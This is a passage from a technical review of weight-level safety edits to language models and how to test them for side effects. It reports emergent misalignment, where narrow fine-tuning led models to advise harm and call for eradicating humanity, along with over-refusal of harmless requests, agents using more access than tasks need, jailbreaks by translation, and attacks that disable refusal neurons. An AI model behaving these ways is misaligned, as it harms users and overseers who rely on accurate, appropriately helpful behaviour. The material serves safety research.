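The theory is plausible but has weak support so far. The directions with the least variation may not affect later layers. In most of the listed layers, the largest variation is more than 10 million times the smallest, which is about the limit of 32-bit precision, so some of these directions may contain little but rounding error. Ren and colleagues found that disturbance and damage rose together for ROME and MEMIT, but both grow as edits accumulate, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

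Most safety edits change the model once, so results for 1,000 fact edits don't predict the effect of a single safety edit. Those results matter more to a developer who patches the model again after each new jailbreak. *KLOD* (2026) suggests that small shifts in the probabilities of unrelated outputs may accumulate over many edits. If 100 equal patches push in the same direction, the total disturbance is 100 times that of one patch. If their directions are random, it is about $\sqrt{100}=10$ times. Safety patches share a purpose, so their effects probably add up faster than those of random patches. The developer should compare each new version with the original model as well as with the previous version.

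### Training that teaches more than its examples

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of narrow training that changed a model's behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to coding requests that contained security holes and did not mention them. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), about 20% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these answers included advice that would electrocute the user and calls to eradicate humanity.

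Even a small update can produce the effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a single rank-one LoRA adapter was enough. Drake and Eberstadt varied the rank when training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the insecure code. The table shows what share of all answers to eight unrelated questions were both coherent and misaligned, and what share were coherent.

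| LoRA rank | Misaligned (%) | Coherent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 79 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 86 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 92 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 93 |

Training all the weights gave only 0.3% in a separate comparison. Drake and Eberstadt argue that a low-rank update has too little freedom to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a malicious persona that the model already contains. The pattern isn't general, since the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, but it shows that training fewer parameters can change a model's behaviour more widely.

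Drake and Eberstadt attached the adapters to every linear layer, so even rank-one adapters could alter most of the model's weights. None of these experiments trained a selected 1% of the weights in place, as SET does.

Evidence also suggests that the effect depends heavily on the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found broad misalignment after training on bad advice, but not after training on good advice about the same subjects. Training on a further 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the effect is robust at all.

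Emergent misalignment therefore shows that narrow training can change behaviour far from its subject, but not how often a safety edit will do so. The researchers picked training data that was harmful and known to produce the effect. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, full training on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned, against about 1% for good medical advice. Safety edits usually train on refusals, so they seem more likely to spread excessive caution than harmful behaviour. Edits that delete or rescale weights without training can't teach the model anything from examples, so they should have only the other two kinds of side effect.

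EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, is a useful template for testing a safety edit. It gives the original and trained models the same prompts, leaves out prompts from the training subject, and adds a control model trained on the same questions with good answers. It also scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, because models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. For four of the eight, though, a refusal counts as good behaviour, so a model that refused everything would look perfect on them. A developer would therefore also need to check EMERGE's separate refusal rates.

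### A lower threshold for refusing

An edit can reduce harmful answers without making the model better at recognising harm. Suppose the model gives each request a danger score and refuses when the score is above a threshold. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless requests that sound alarming and 2 for harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
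|---|---|---|
| Before the edit, threshold 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Threshold lowered to 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Harmful mean raised to 3, threshold 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

The last two models refuse the same share of harmful requests, but only one of them has become better at telling the two kinds apart. Signal detection theory measures this ability by

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $H$ and $F$ are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on the normal curve. It is 2 for the first two models and 3 for the last. If $d'$ stays the same after an edit, the whole safety gain could have come from a lower threshold.

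Some safety methods seem to work largely this way. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared two earlier methods. R2D made models refuse many more harmful requests, but often far more harmless ones too. SafeChain led to fewer refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection. In *STAR-S* (2026), ZeroThink raised the average over-refusal rate of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from 12.9% to 32.9%.

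A shift in the threshold isn't inevitable, though. In the same comparison, ordinary safety fine-tuning left over-refusal at 11.6%. Sun and colleagues' weight edit to Llama-2-7B-Chat is further evidence. If it had only moved the threshold, its gain in refusals under attack would have come with refusals of about 93% of harmless prompts, but the edited model refused 66.4%. (The harmful requests carried attack suffixes and the harmless ones didn't, so the edit may mainly have made the suffixes less effective.)

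The standard tests for over-refusal use harmless prompts that contain risky-sounding words. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two of them, XSTest and OR-Bench, and measures over-refusal together with harmful compliance. Tests of safety edits should also measure both. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing remedies don't explain why models trained on correct labels still refuse harmless requests.

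These tests also have limited reach. XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so small differences mean little. In *STAR-S*, a safety prompt raised over-refusal by 2 points on XSTest, which is five prompts, and lowered it by 2 points on OKTest, a similar test. A test whose prompts contain alarming words could also easily miss the refusals of financial questions that appeared after Orgad and colleagues' deletions, because an ordinary question about savings has no alarming words.

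### Other languages

Most safety edits have been developed and tested mainly in English. Zhao and colleagues found that the safety neurons for different languages overlap little, typically under 30%, and concluded that safety doesn't transfer between languages. If they are right, tests in English can't show how an edit affected the model's safety in Thai.

*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) finds safety neurons that English shares with other languages, and trains only the English safety neurons to make refusals more consistent across languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that safety neurons overlap more among languages with plenty of training data than among those with little. Strengthening these neurons helped where a language shared them with English, and failed where it relied on different ones. A safety edit made in English may therefore carry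 over to Italian better than to Yoruba, but the developer would have to test both.

A high rate of harmful answers in another language may predate the edit. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and finds large safety gaps between languages in models that nobody had edited this way. In one study, translating harmful requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safety training 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for widely used languages. To tell an old weakness from a regression, the developer needs results from before the edit in every language, as in this invented example.

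| Language and measure | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful requests fulfilled | 40% | 5% | Gain |
| Thai, harmful requests fulfilled | 60% | 60% | Weakness the edit didn't touch |
| Vietnamese, harmful requests fulfilled | 45% | 55% | Regression |
| Italian, harmless requests refused | 5% | 20% | Regression |

The edited model is safer only in some languages, so the Thai result limits what the developer can claim even though it isn't a regression.

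Translated English tests are a reasonable start, but Lemofouet and colleagues found that they miss culture-specific harms. One study in their review describes a model that presented toxic local products as safe in Hausa. Models also follow instructions less reliably in languages with little training data, so a harmless response may mean that the model misunderstood the request rather than refused it. Someone who reads the language should check a sample of the responses.

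### Topics next to the edit

A search should start with subjects similar to the edited one, where side effects are most likely. For each subject in the identification dataset and the training data, the developer can write harmless requests that use the same vocabulary or serve a legitimate version of the same goal. If the subject is malware, these could be questions about removing malware, analysing a suspicious file or teaching a security class. The results on narrow unlearning suggest that the developer could also compare the model's internal vectors for many subjects and test those most similar to the edited one.

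*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which edits models to stop them reciting memorised text, also tests them in other contexts that require the same words as the deleted text. The equivalent test for a safety edit would use situations that call for words common in refusals. For example, a customer-service model should apologise for a late parcel and still help the customer.

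The developer should also test nearby requests that the original model correctly refused. An edit that strengthens refusals of one kind of request could weaken refusals of another, and an average ASR might hide the loss.

### Comparing outputs on unlabelled prompts

Topic tests find only the regressions the developer thought to look for. To search more widely, developers can run the original and edited models on thousands of varied prompts, preferably from real users, and look for differences in behaviour. They don't need correct answers for these prompts, because they are comparing the edited model with the original.

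The cheapest way is to generate a response with the original model, run the edited model over the same text, and compare the probabilities the two assign to each next token. *Output Vector Editing* does this on random contexts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the original model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the edited model's. If the chance that a response opens with a refusal rises from 2% to 20%, and nothing else changes, the divergence at the first token is about 0.15. Averaged over a 300-token response that is otherwise unaffected, it is only 0.0005, which would be easy to overlook. So it makes sense to rank prompts by the largest divergence in the first few tokens as well as by the average.

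The developer can then use both models to generate full responses to the top few hundred prompts, with several seeds, and read them side by side. Many differences will be harmless changes of wording. A difference counts as a regression only if the edited model's responses are worse and the original model doesn't produce equally bad ones under other seeds.

Yang and colleagues propose perplexity as a quicker check. It is good at catching a model that has stopped writing sensibly, but less useful for detecting subtle damage. In the study of 1,000 fact edits, perplexity rose from 9.8 to 29.0 with gentle LoRA, which left MMLU scores intact, and to 30.7 with AlphaEdit, which reduced them to the level of guessing. With MEMIT it rose only to 11.5, although the model's judgement of documents suffered about as much as with gentle LoRA.

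### Long conversations and tool use

Nearly all the tests so far use a single question and answer. Many models now work as agents, which search, run code or change files over many steps, and an edit could affect them in ways a single answer won't show. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates for single turns and for longer tasks with tools. The rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average across eight models, in no consistent direction. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which refused substantially more often in the longer tasks. This matters because editing experiments often use models from this family.

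Refusals also have different consequences in the middle of a task. An agent that moves half of a company's files and then refuses to continue may leave things worse than if it had never started. *AgentBoundary* (2026) therefore looks for benchmarks that measure whether an agent completes valid tasks and check its intermediate actions or the state of its environment as well as its final message. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks that use tools, separates justified refusals from unnecessary ones and looks for unsafe actions such as sharing restricted data.

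*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out that an agent can accept a legitimate task and use more access than the task requires. Counting refusals and compliances can't detect this, so the developer also needs to compare which tools the original and edited models used, with what permissions, and what they changed.

A reasonable test set for an edited model would include harmless conversations of 20 turns or more, some with an alarming word early on that later becomes irrelevant, and tasks where the model has to use conflicting documents. The damage found in fact editing is a reason to include the tasks with conflicting documents, though nobody knows whether safety edits cause the same damage.

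### A random edit of equal size

The stricter random-selection control, which matches the number of weights in each matrix, can also help explain regressions if the developer scales the random changes to match the total distance the safety edit moves the weights in each layer. If the random edit causes the same regressions, the model is probably sensitive to any disturbance of that size, and a smaller edit might help. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely the weights the developer selected or the direction in which they moved. Several random edits are better than one, since a single edit could be unusually harmless.

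A second control for a trained edit is to train the same weights for the same number of steps on helpful answers to ordinary requests. If a regression appears only after training on refusals, it likely comes from what the model learned from them. If it appears after both kinds of training, any training of those weights may cause it.

Both controls have limits. In the study of 1,000 fact edits, an aggressive LoRA setting wrecked the Mistral model, but so did random noise of matching size, so the comparison was uninformative. A regression, such as reluctance to discuss medication, is also still a problem even if a random edit would have caused one just as large.

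### How many prompts a search needs

If a fault affects a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ random prompts all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For a fault on one prompt in 1,000, 500 prompts miss it $0.999^{500}\approx61\%$ of the time.

| Fault affects | Chance that 500 prompts miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 100 | 0.7% | 299 |
| 1 prompt in 1,000 | 61% | 2,995 |
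| 1 prompt in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

Having a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects a fraction $p$ of prompts takes about $3/p$ prompts. This assumes that the fault shows every time and that the reader or judge always recognises it. If they catch only 60% of cases, finding a fault that affects one prompt in 1,000 takes about 5,000 prompts.

Randomness in the responses raises the number further. Suppose the fault appears in half of the responses to each affected prompt. With 3,000 responses to spend, one response to each of 3,000 prompts finds the fault 78% of the time, while five responses to each of 600 prompts find it only 44% of the time. When searching for unknown faults, new prompts are therefore worth more than repeats. (Repeats are still useful for measuring how often a known dangerous request succeeds.)

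An edit can also cause several faults. If it causes ten unrelated ones, each affecting one prompt in 1,000, testing 2,995 prompts gives only about a 60% chance of finding them all. A 95% chance requires about 5,300 prompts.

Testing by topic can be far more efficient when a fault is concentrated in one topic. Suppose the edited model wrongly refuses 10% of questions about infectious disease, and these make up 1% of all prompts. The fault then affects one prompt in 1,000, so a random search needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it. Only 29 questions about infectious disease would give the same chance. Asking 29 questions on each of 200 topics takes 5,800 prompts, and gives a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 10% of the questions on any one topic. This works only if the list includes the right topic, so the developer also needs random prompts.

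If the reader finds no faults in the responses to 3,000 random prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that faults the reader would recognise affect fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. A service that handles a million such prompts a day could still produce nearly 1,000 faults daily. The estimate also doesn't cover languages, conversation lengths or tools that the sample left out. To find rarer faults, the developer can release the edited model to a small share of users first, keep the original running for comparison, and read the conversations in which users complain or repeat a question after a refusal.

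## Keeping the gain when the model is trained again

Few models stay as their developer released them. Companies fine-tune them for medicine or finance, compress them to run on cheaper hardware and combine them with other models. Any of these changes can unintentionally weaken a safety edit.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Later training lowers the loss on a new task, and that loss has no term for safety. If the changes that help with the task also make refusals less likely, the model becomes less safe even though every training example is harmless. This is the reverse of the gradient conflict that lets refusal training damage ordinary answers. Training on arithmetic problems could plausibly have this effect, because every example shows the model answering, and a model that became more likely to answer any request would still fit the data.

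Zhao and colleagues measured this by training two chat models on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. The table gives the ASR for plainly worded harmful requests. RSN-Tune is a variant of SN-Tune designed to survive later training.

| Model | Unedited, before GSM8K | Unedited, after | SN-Tune, after | RSN-Tune, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 0% | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% | 79% | 72% | 41% |

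SN-Tune had cut the Mistral model's ASR on these requests from 36% to 0%. After GSM8K training it was 72%, only 7 points below the unedited model with the same training. The rates are all whole numbers, which suggests a test of 100 prompts, so even those 7 points could be chance. (The Llama model already refused everything, so SN-Tune had no visible gain to lose.)

The keyword rule probably makes the damage look worse than it was. A model just trained on GSM8K might respond to a harmful request with a made-up sum, which the rule would count as a successful attack. This matters less when comparing the last three columns, because those models all had the same arithmetic training.

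### Whether a gain in few weights is easier to lose

It seems natural that a gain held in a small number of weights would be fragile, since later training has to disturb only those. A simple calculation gives a more mixed answer. Suppose a safety gain $G$ is shared equally among $k$ weights, and the edit moved each one by a distance $d$. Later training then moves each by $\varepsilon$. If those later moves have random signs, they typically change the gain by

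$$\frac{\varepsilon}{d}\cdot\frac{G}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

With 40,000 weights and $\varepsilon=d$, the loss from random drift is 0.5% of the gain, so drift does little harm even to a very small edit. The loss is much larger if later training tends to push the weights back. If 60% of them move back and 40% move further in the direction of the edit, the model loses 20% of the gain at $\varepsilon=d$, whether the edit changed 40,000 weights or 80 million.

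By this reasoning, how far each weight moved matters more than how many weights moved. Qi and colleagues' SET method trains for 100 steps, and their later task training runs for 1,000 steps at the same learning rate, so it could move each weight up to ten times as far as the edit did. Later training is less likely to reverse the deletion of a large weight. If the edit set a weight of 0.1 to zero, those 1,000 steps would restore at most about a fifth of it. This may be why Orgad and colleagues' deletions kept most of their advantage in Llama after harmless instruction training, although 30 harmful examples largely undid them.

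The calculation leaves out higher-order effects, which strengthen the case for worrying about concentration. When Qi and colleagues added noise to seven instruction-tuned models, disturbing the most critical 0.1% of weights produced 41% to 61% of the rise in ASR that came from disturbing the top 5%. A large disturbance to a few weights can therefore do serious damage even if it has no consistent direction. However, those experiments tested the safety the models already had, and the gain from an edit may be more or less concentrated.

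Concentration also helps, because a developer who knows which weights hold the gain can try to keep later training from changing them. There are two ways to do this.

### Placing the gain where ordinary tasks don't reach

Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss after GSM8K training to the overlap between safety neurons and foundation neurons, and RSN-Tune does not change the shared neurons. RSN-Tune does not restrict the later training, so it could protect a model even when someone else fine-tunes it.

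The protection was partial on the Llama model, with an ASR of 26% instead of 41%. Arithmetic accuracy was about the same with RSN-Tune (26.2%) as without any edit (26.5%).

For the Mistral model, the verdict depends on the comparison. Its final ASR of 41% is slightly worse than the 36% it had before anyone edited or trained it. But an unedited model with the same arithmetic training reached 79%, so RSN-Tune was worth 38 points at the end. It can't have been worth more than 36 points at the start. Relative to an unedited model, the edit may have lost nothing, while the arithmetic training made both models less safe. (The paper doesn't give the ASR of the RSN-Tune models before GSM8K, which would settle how much they lost.)

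It isn't clear why the method works. It identifies foundation neurons using Wikipedia articles, and solving GSM8K problems may use different ones. With an optimiser such as AdamW, even neurons that the new task hardly uses can drift. The gain might also come from training fewer neurons. A control that trained the same number of randomly chosen safety neurons would show whether avoiding the overlap is what helps.

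### Restricting the later training

Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), also by Qi and colleagues, restricts the later training instead. The developer ranks all weights by Expected Safety Impact and keeps the critical ones fixed while the model learns the new task. Qi and colleagues tested it on news classification (AGNews), medical questions (MedicalQA) and GSM8K. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct, which started with an ASR of 15.0% on HarmBench.

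| New task | ASR, random 10% trained | ASR, SPA | Task score before | Task score, random | Task score, SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 25.4% | 15.8% | 78.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| MedicalQA | 24.1% | 16.1% | 80.5 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| GSM8K | 26.1% | 15.6% | 71.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 |

SPA raised the ASR by 0.6 to 1.1 points, while training a random 10% of the weights raised it by 9.1 to 11.1 points. The model learned the new tasks equally well either way. Results were similar for two Qwen2.5 models. With 400 prompts, a rise of one point is too small to distinguish from no change, but the difference between SPA and random selection is large and appears in all nine comparisons. The abstract's claim that safety falls by less than 1% slightly understates the loss, since the ASR rose by up to 2.0 points on WildJailbreak.

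In these experiments, SPA trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores and freezes the other 90%, which is more than its description as freezing the safety-critical weights suggests. The paper's algorithm instead freezes a small critical set and trains everything else. That version could do much worse, because with 99% of the weights being trained, billions of small effects on safety can add up. Frozen weights also receive different inputs once earlier layers change. This could help explain why earlier studies that froze only the critical weights disagreed about whether it worked.

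SPA and the methods it was compared with all trained 10% of the weights. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out full fine-tuning, which most developers would use. Qi and colleagues call SPA's task performance comparable to standard fine-tuning, but they report full fine-tuning results only for SET, not for these tasks. A developer therefore can't tell how much task performance SPA loses relative to full fine-tuning, or how much full fine-tuning would have reduced safety.

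Their comparison with RSN-Tune is also hard to use. They describe the method as training the new task into the safety neurons outside the overlap, whereas Zhao and colleagues train those neurons on refusals beforehand. The resulting ASR increases of 7.7 to 9.9 points on HarmBench are therefore weak evidence about the original method.

The most useful experiment missing from the paper would be to make a SET edit and then protect it with SPA. Qi and colleagues instead apply SET to base models and SPA to models that Meta and Alibaba had already made safe. SPA needs the cooperation of whoever does the later training, so it suits a company that fine-tunes its own models better than one that publishes its weights.

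### Spreading refusals over more of the network

A developer could also try to make the model depend less on any small set of weights. Anyone who can download a model can look for the few components its refusals rely on and disable them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to remove this weakness by training the model to refuse without those components.

They first find neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, about 5% of the neurons in two of the three MLP matrices. They freeze these neurons and switch off the most important fifth. Then they train the rest of the model on pairs of responses, using direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the loss is

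$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred response more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than the reference model does. The developer switches off another fifth of the safety neurons every 200 steps, until all are off after 800 steps. When training ends, the developer switches them all back on, so the model has its old safety neurons and what the other weights learned without them.

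This method trains every layer except the first and last, or at least about 79% of the weights in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so it is far from a small edit.

The first result column below shows StrongREJECT scores after an attack that disables safety neurons, using the worst of five attempts for each prompt. The second shows the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled, averaged over ten kinds of rewording.

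| Model | Score with neurons disabled | Reworded requests fulfilled (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 41.6 → 13.2 | 2 → 4 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 48.3 → 17.8 | 5 → 1 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 53.1 → 33.0 | 4 → 4 | −3.2 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 68.8 → 27.2 | 3 → 1 | +0.7 |

Scores also fell under two attacks that locate safety components in other ways, so the models hadn't simply adapted to one search method. Letting the attack disable three times as many neurons raised the scores to between 0.25 and 0.39, still well below the original models' scores.

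Most other capability scores changed by less than 4 points, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 9 to 14. The over-refusal results are less reassuring than they look because they come from 100 XSTest prompts, and the training data included the other 150 prompts from the same test. Even so, the Llama 3 model trained with Deep Refusal, a rival method that also used XSTest prompts in training, refused 48% of the 100.

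An ablation on the Gemma model helps separate the effect of switching off neurons from the effect of extra safety training. Preference training alone lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons gave 0.50. The full method reached 0.23, so the choice of neurons seems to matter a lot, at least in this one small model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they infer how widely refusals are spread from the attacks that fail, rather than measuring it directly.

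They don't test whether the gain survives later training. They leave deliberate fine-tuning attacks out of scope and report no ordinary fine-tuning afterwards. Resistance to disabling a few neurons is weak evidence that the gain would survive, because fine-tuning can change every weight at once, including those trained to produce refusals as a backup. The easiest test would be to repeat Zhao and colleagues' GSM8K training on these models.

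### Repairing the model afterwards

If later training removes the safety gain, the developer can restore it. *NeST* tests this on ten publicly available models that others had fine-tuned for purposes such as medicine, finance and programming. It trains the clusters of neurons already found in each original model instead of searching for them again.

The fine-tuned versions had an average ASR of 53.8% on disguised requests, up from 44.5% for the originals, and nine of the ten had become less safe. The largest increase was from 25.7% to 58.0%, in a Phi-4-mini model fine-tuned for Chinese reasoning and science. After the repair, the average was 0.8% and no model exceeded 1.6%.

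These models had no safety edit before their fine-tuning, so the results show that repair can work, but not how long a NeST edit lasts. They also don't prove that the old neuron positions were still the right ones, since training other neurons on thousands of refusals might work almost as well. Repair is practical when the developer controls the final model, but it is another safety edit and can cause new regressions, including in the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to add.

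### What to test again after each change

To measure how much of an edit's gain remains, the developer needs to test both the original and the edited model, each with and without the later change. For Mistral with SN-Tune, the ASR gap between the edited and unedited models was 36 points before GSM8K training and 7 afterwards, so about a fifth of the gain remained. Testing only the final model would have given an ASR of 72% without showing whether the edit still helped.

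| Later change | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, including LoRA | The paired safety test, over-refusal and capability, plus harmless and harmful requests about the new subject and in any new language |
| Another safety edit | All of these, compared with the original model as well as the previous version |
| Quantization | The paired safety test at the temperatures used in deployment, over-refusal, and answer flips with a new noise floor |
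| Merging with another model | Everything, as for a new model |

After any of these changes, developers should rerun jailbreak-search attacks from scratch. A developer who publishes weights can also test the edited model before release by fine-tuning it on a few common harmless datasets. Each run should be repeated with several different seeds, because Fraser and colleagues saw a 9-point spread between seeds.

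The experiments above all concern further training. Simple arithmetic suggests how quantization would affect an edit. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.06 and 0.06, and 4-bit storage rounds each to one of 16 evenly spaced values, 0.008 apart. If an edit moved a weight by 0.002, rounding erases the change about 75% of the time and enlarges it to 0.008 the other 25%. The average change is still 0.002, so an edit spread over millions of weights should keep most of its first-order effect, while one that relies on a few thousand depends more on how those particular weights round. A weight that the edit set to zero would become 0.004 or −0.004, unless the 16 values are shifted to include zero.

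Rounding also changes the rest of the model and could flip borderline refusals, much as compression flips answers on capability tests. The safety test should therefore use the compressed file that people will run.

The effect of merging depends on the recipe. If a developer averages an edited model equally with another model based on the same unedited original, every change made by the edit shrinks by half, and deleted weights return at about half their old size. To first order, half the safety gain goes too, though refusals could fall by much more or less than half if many requests sit near the borderline. Another recipe adds the other model's changes to the edited model:

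$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{edited}}+(\theta_{\text{task}}-\theta_{\text{original}}).$$

Merging the edited model with one trained on a task keeps the edit at full strength, but it also carries over any effect the task training had on safety. If the other model had learned arithmetic from GSM8K, for example, the merged model could refuse harmful requests less often, much as Zhao and colleagues' models did.
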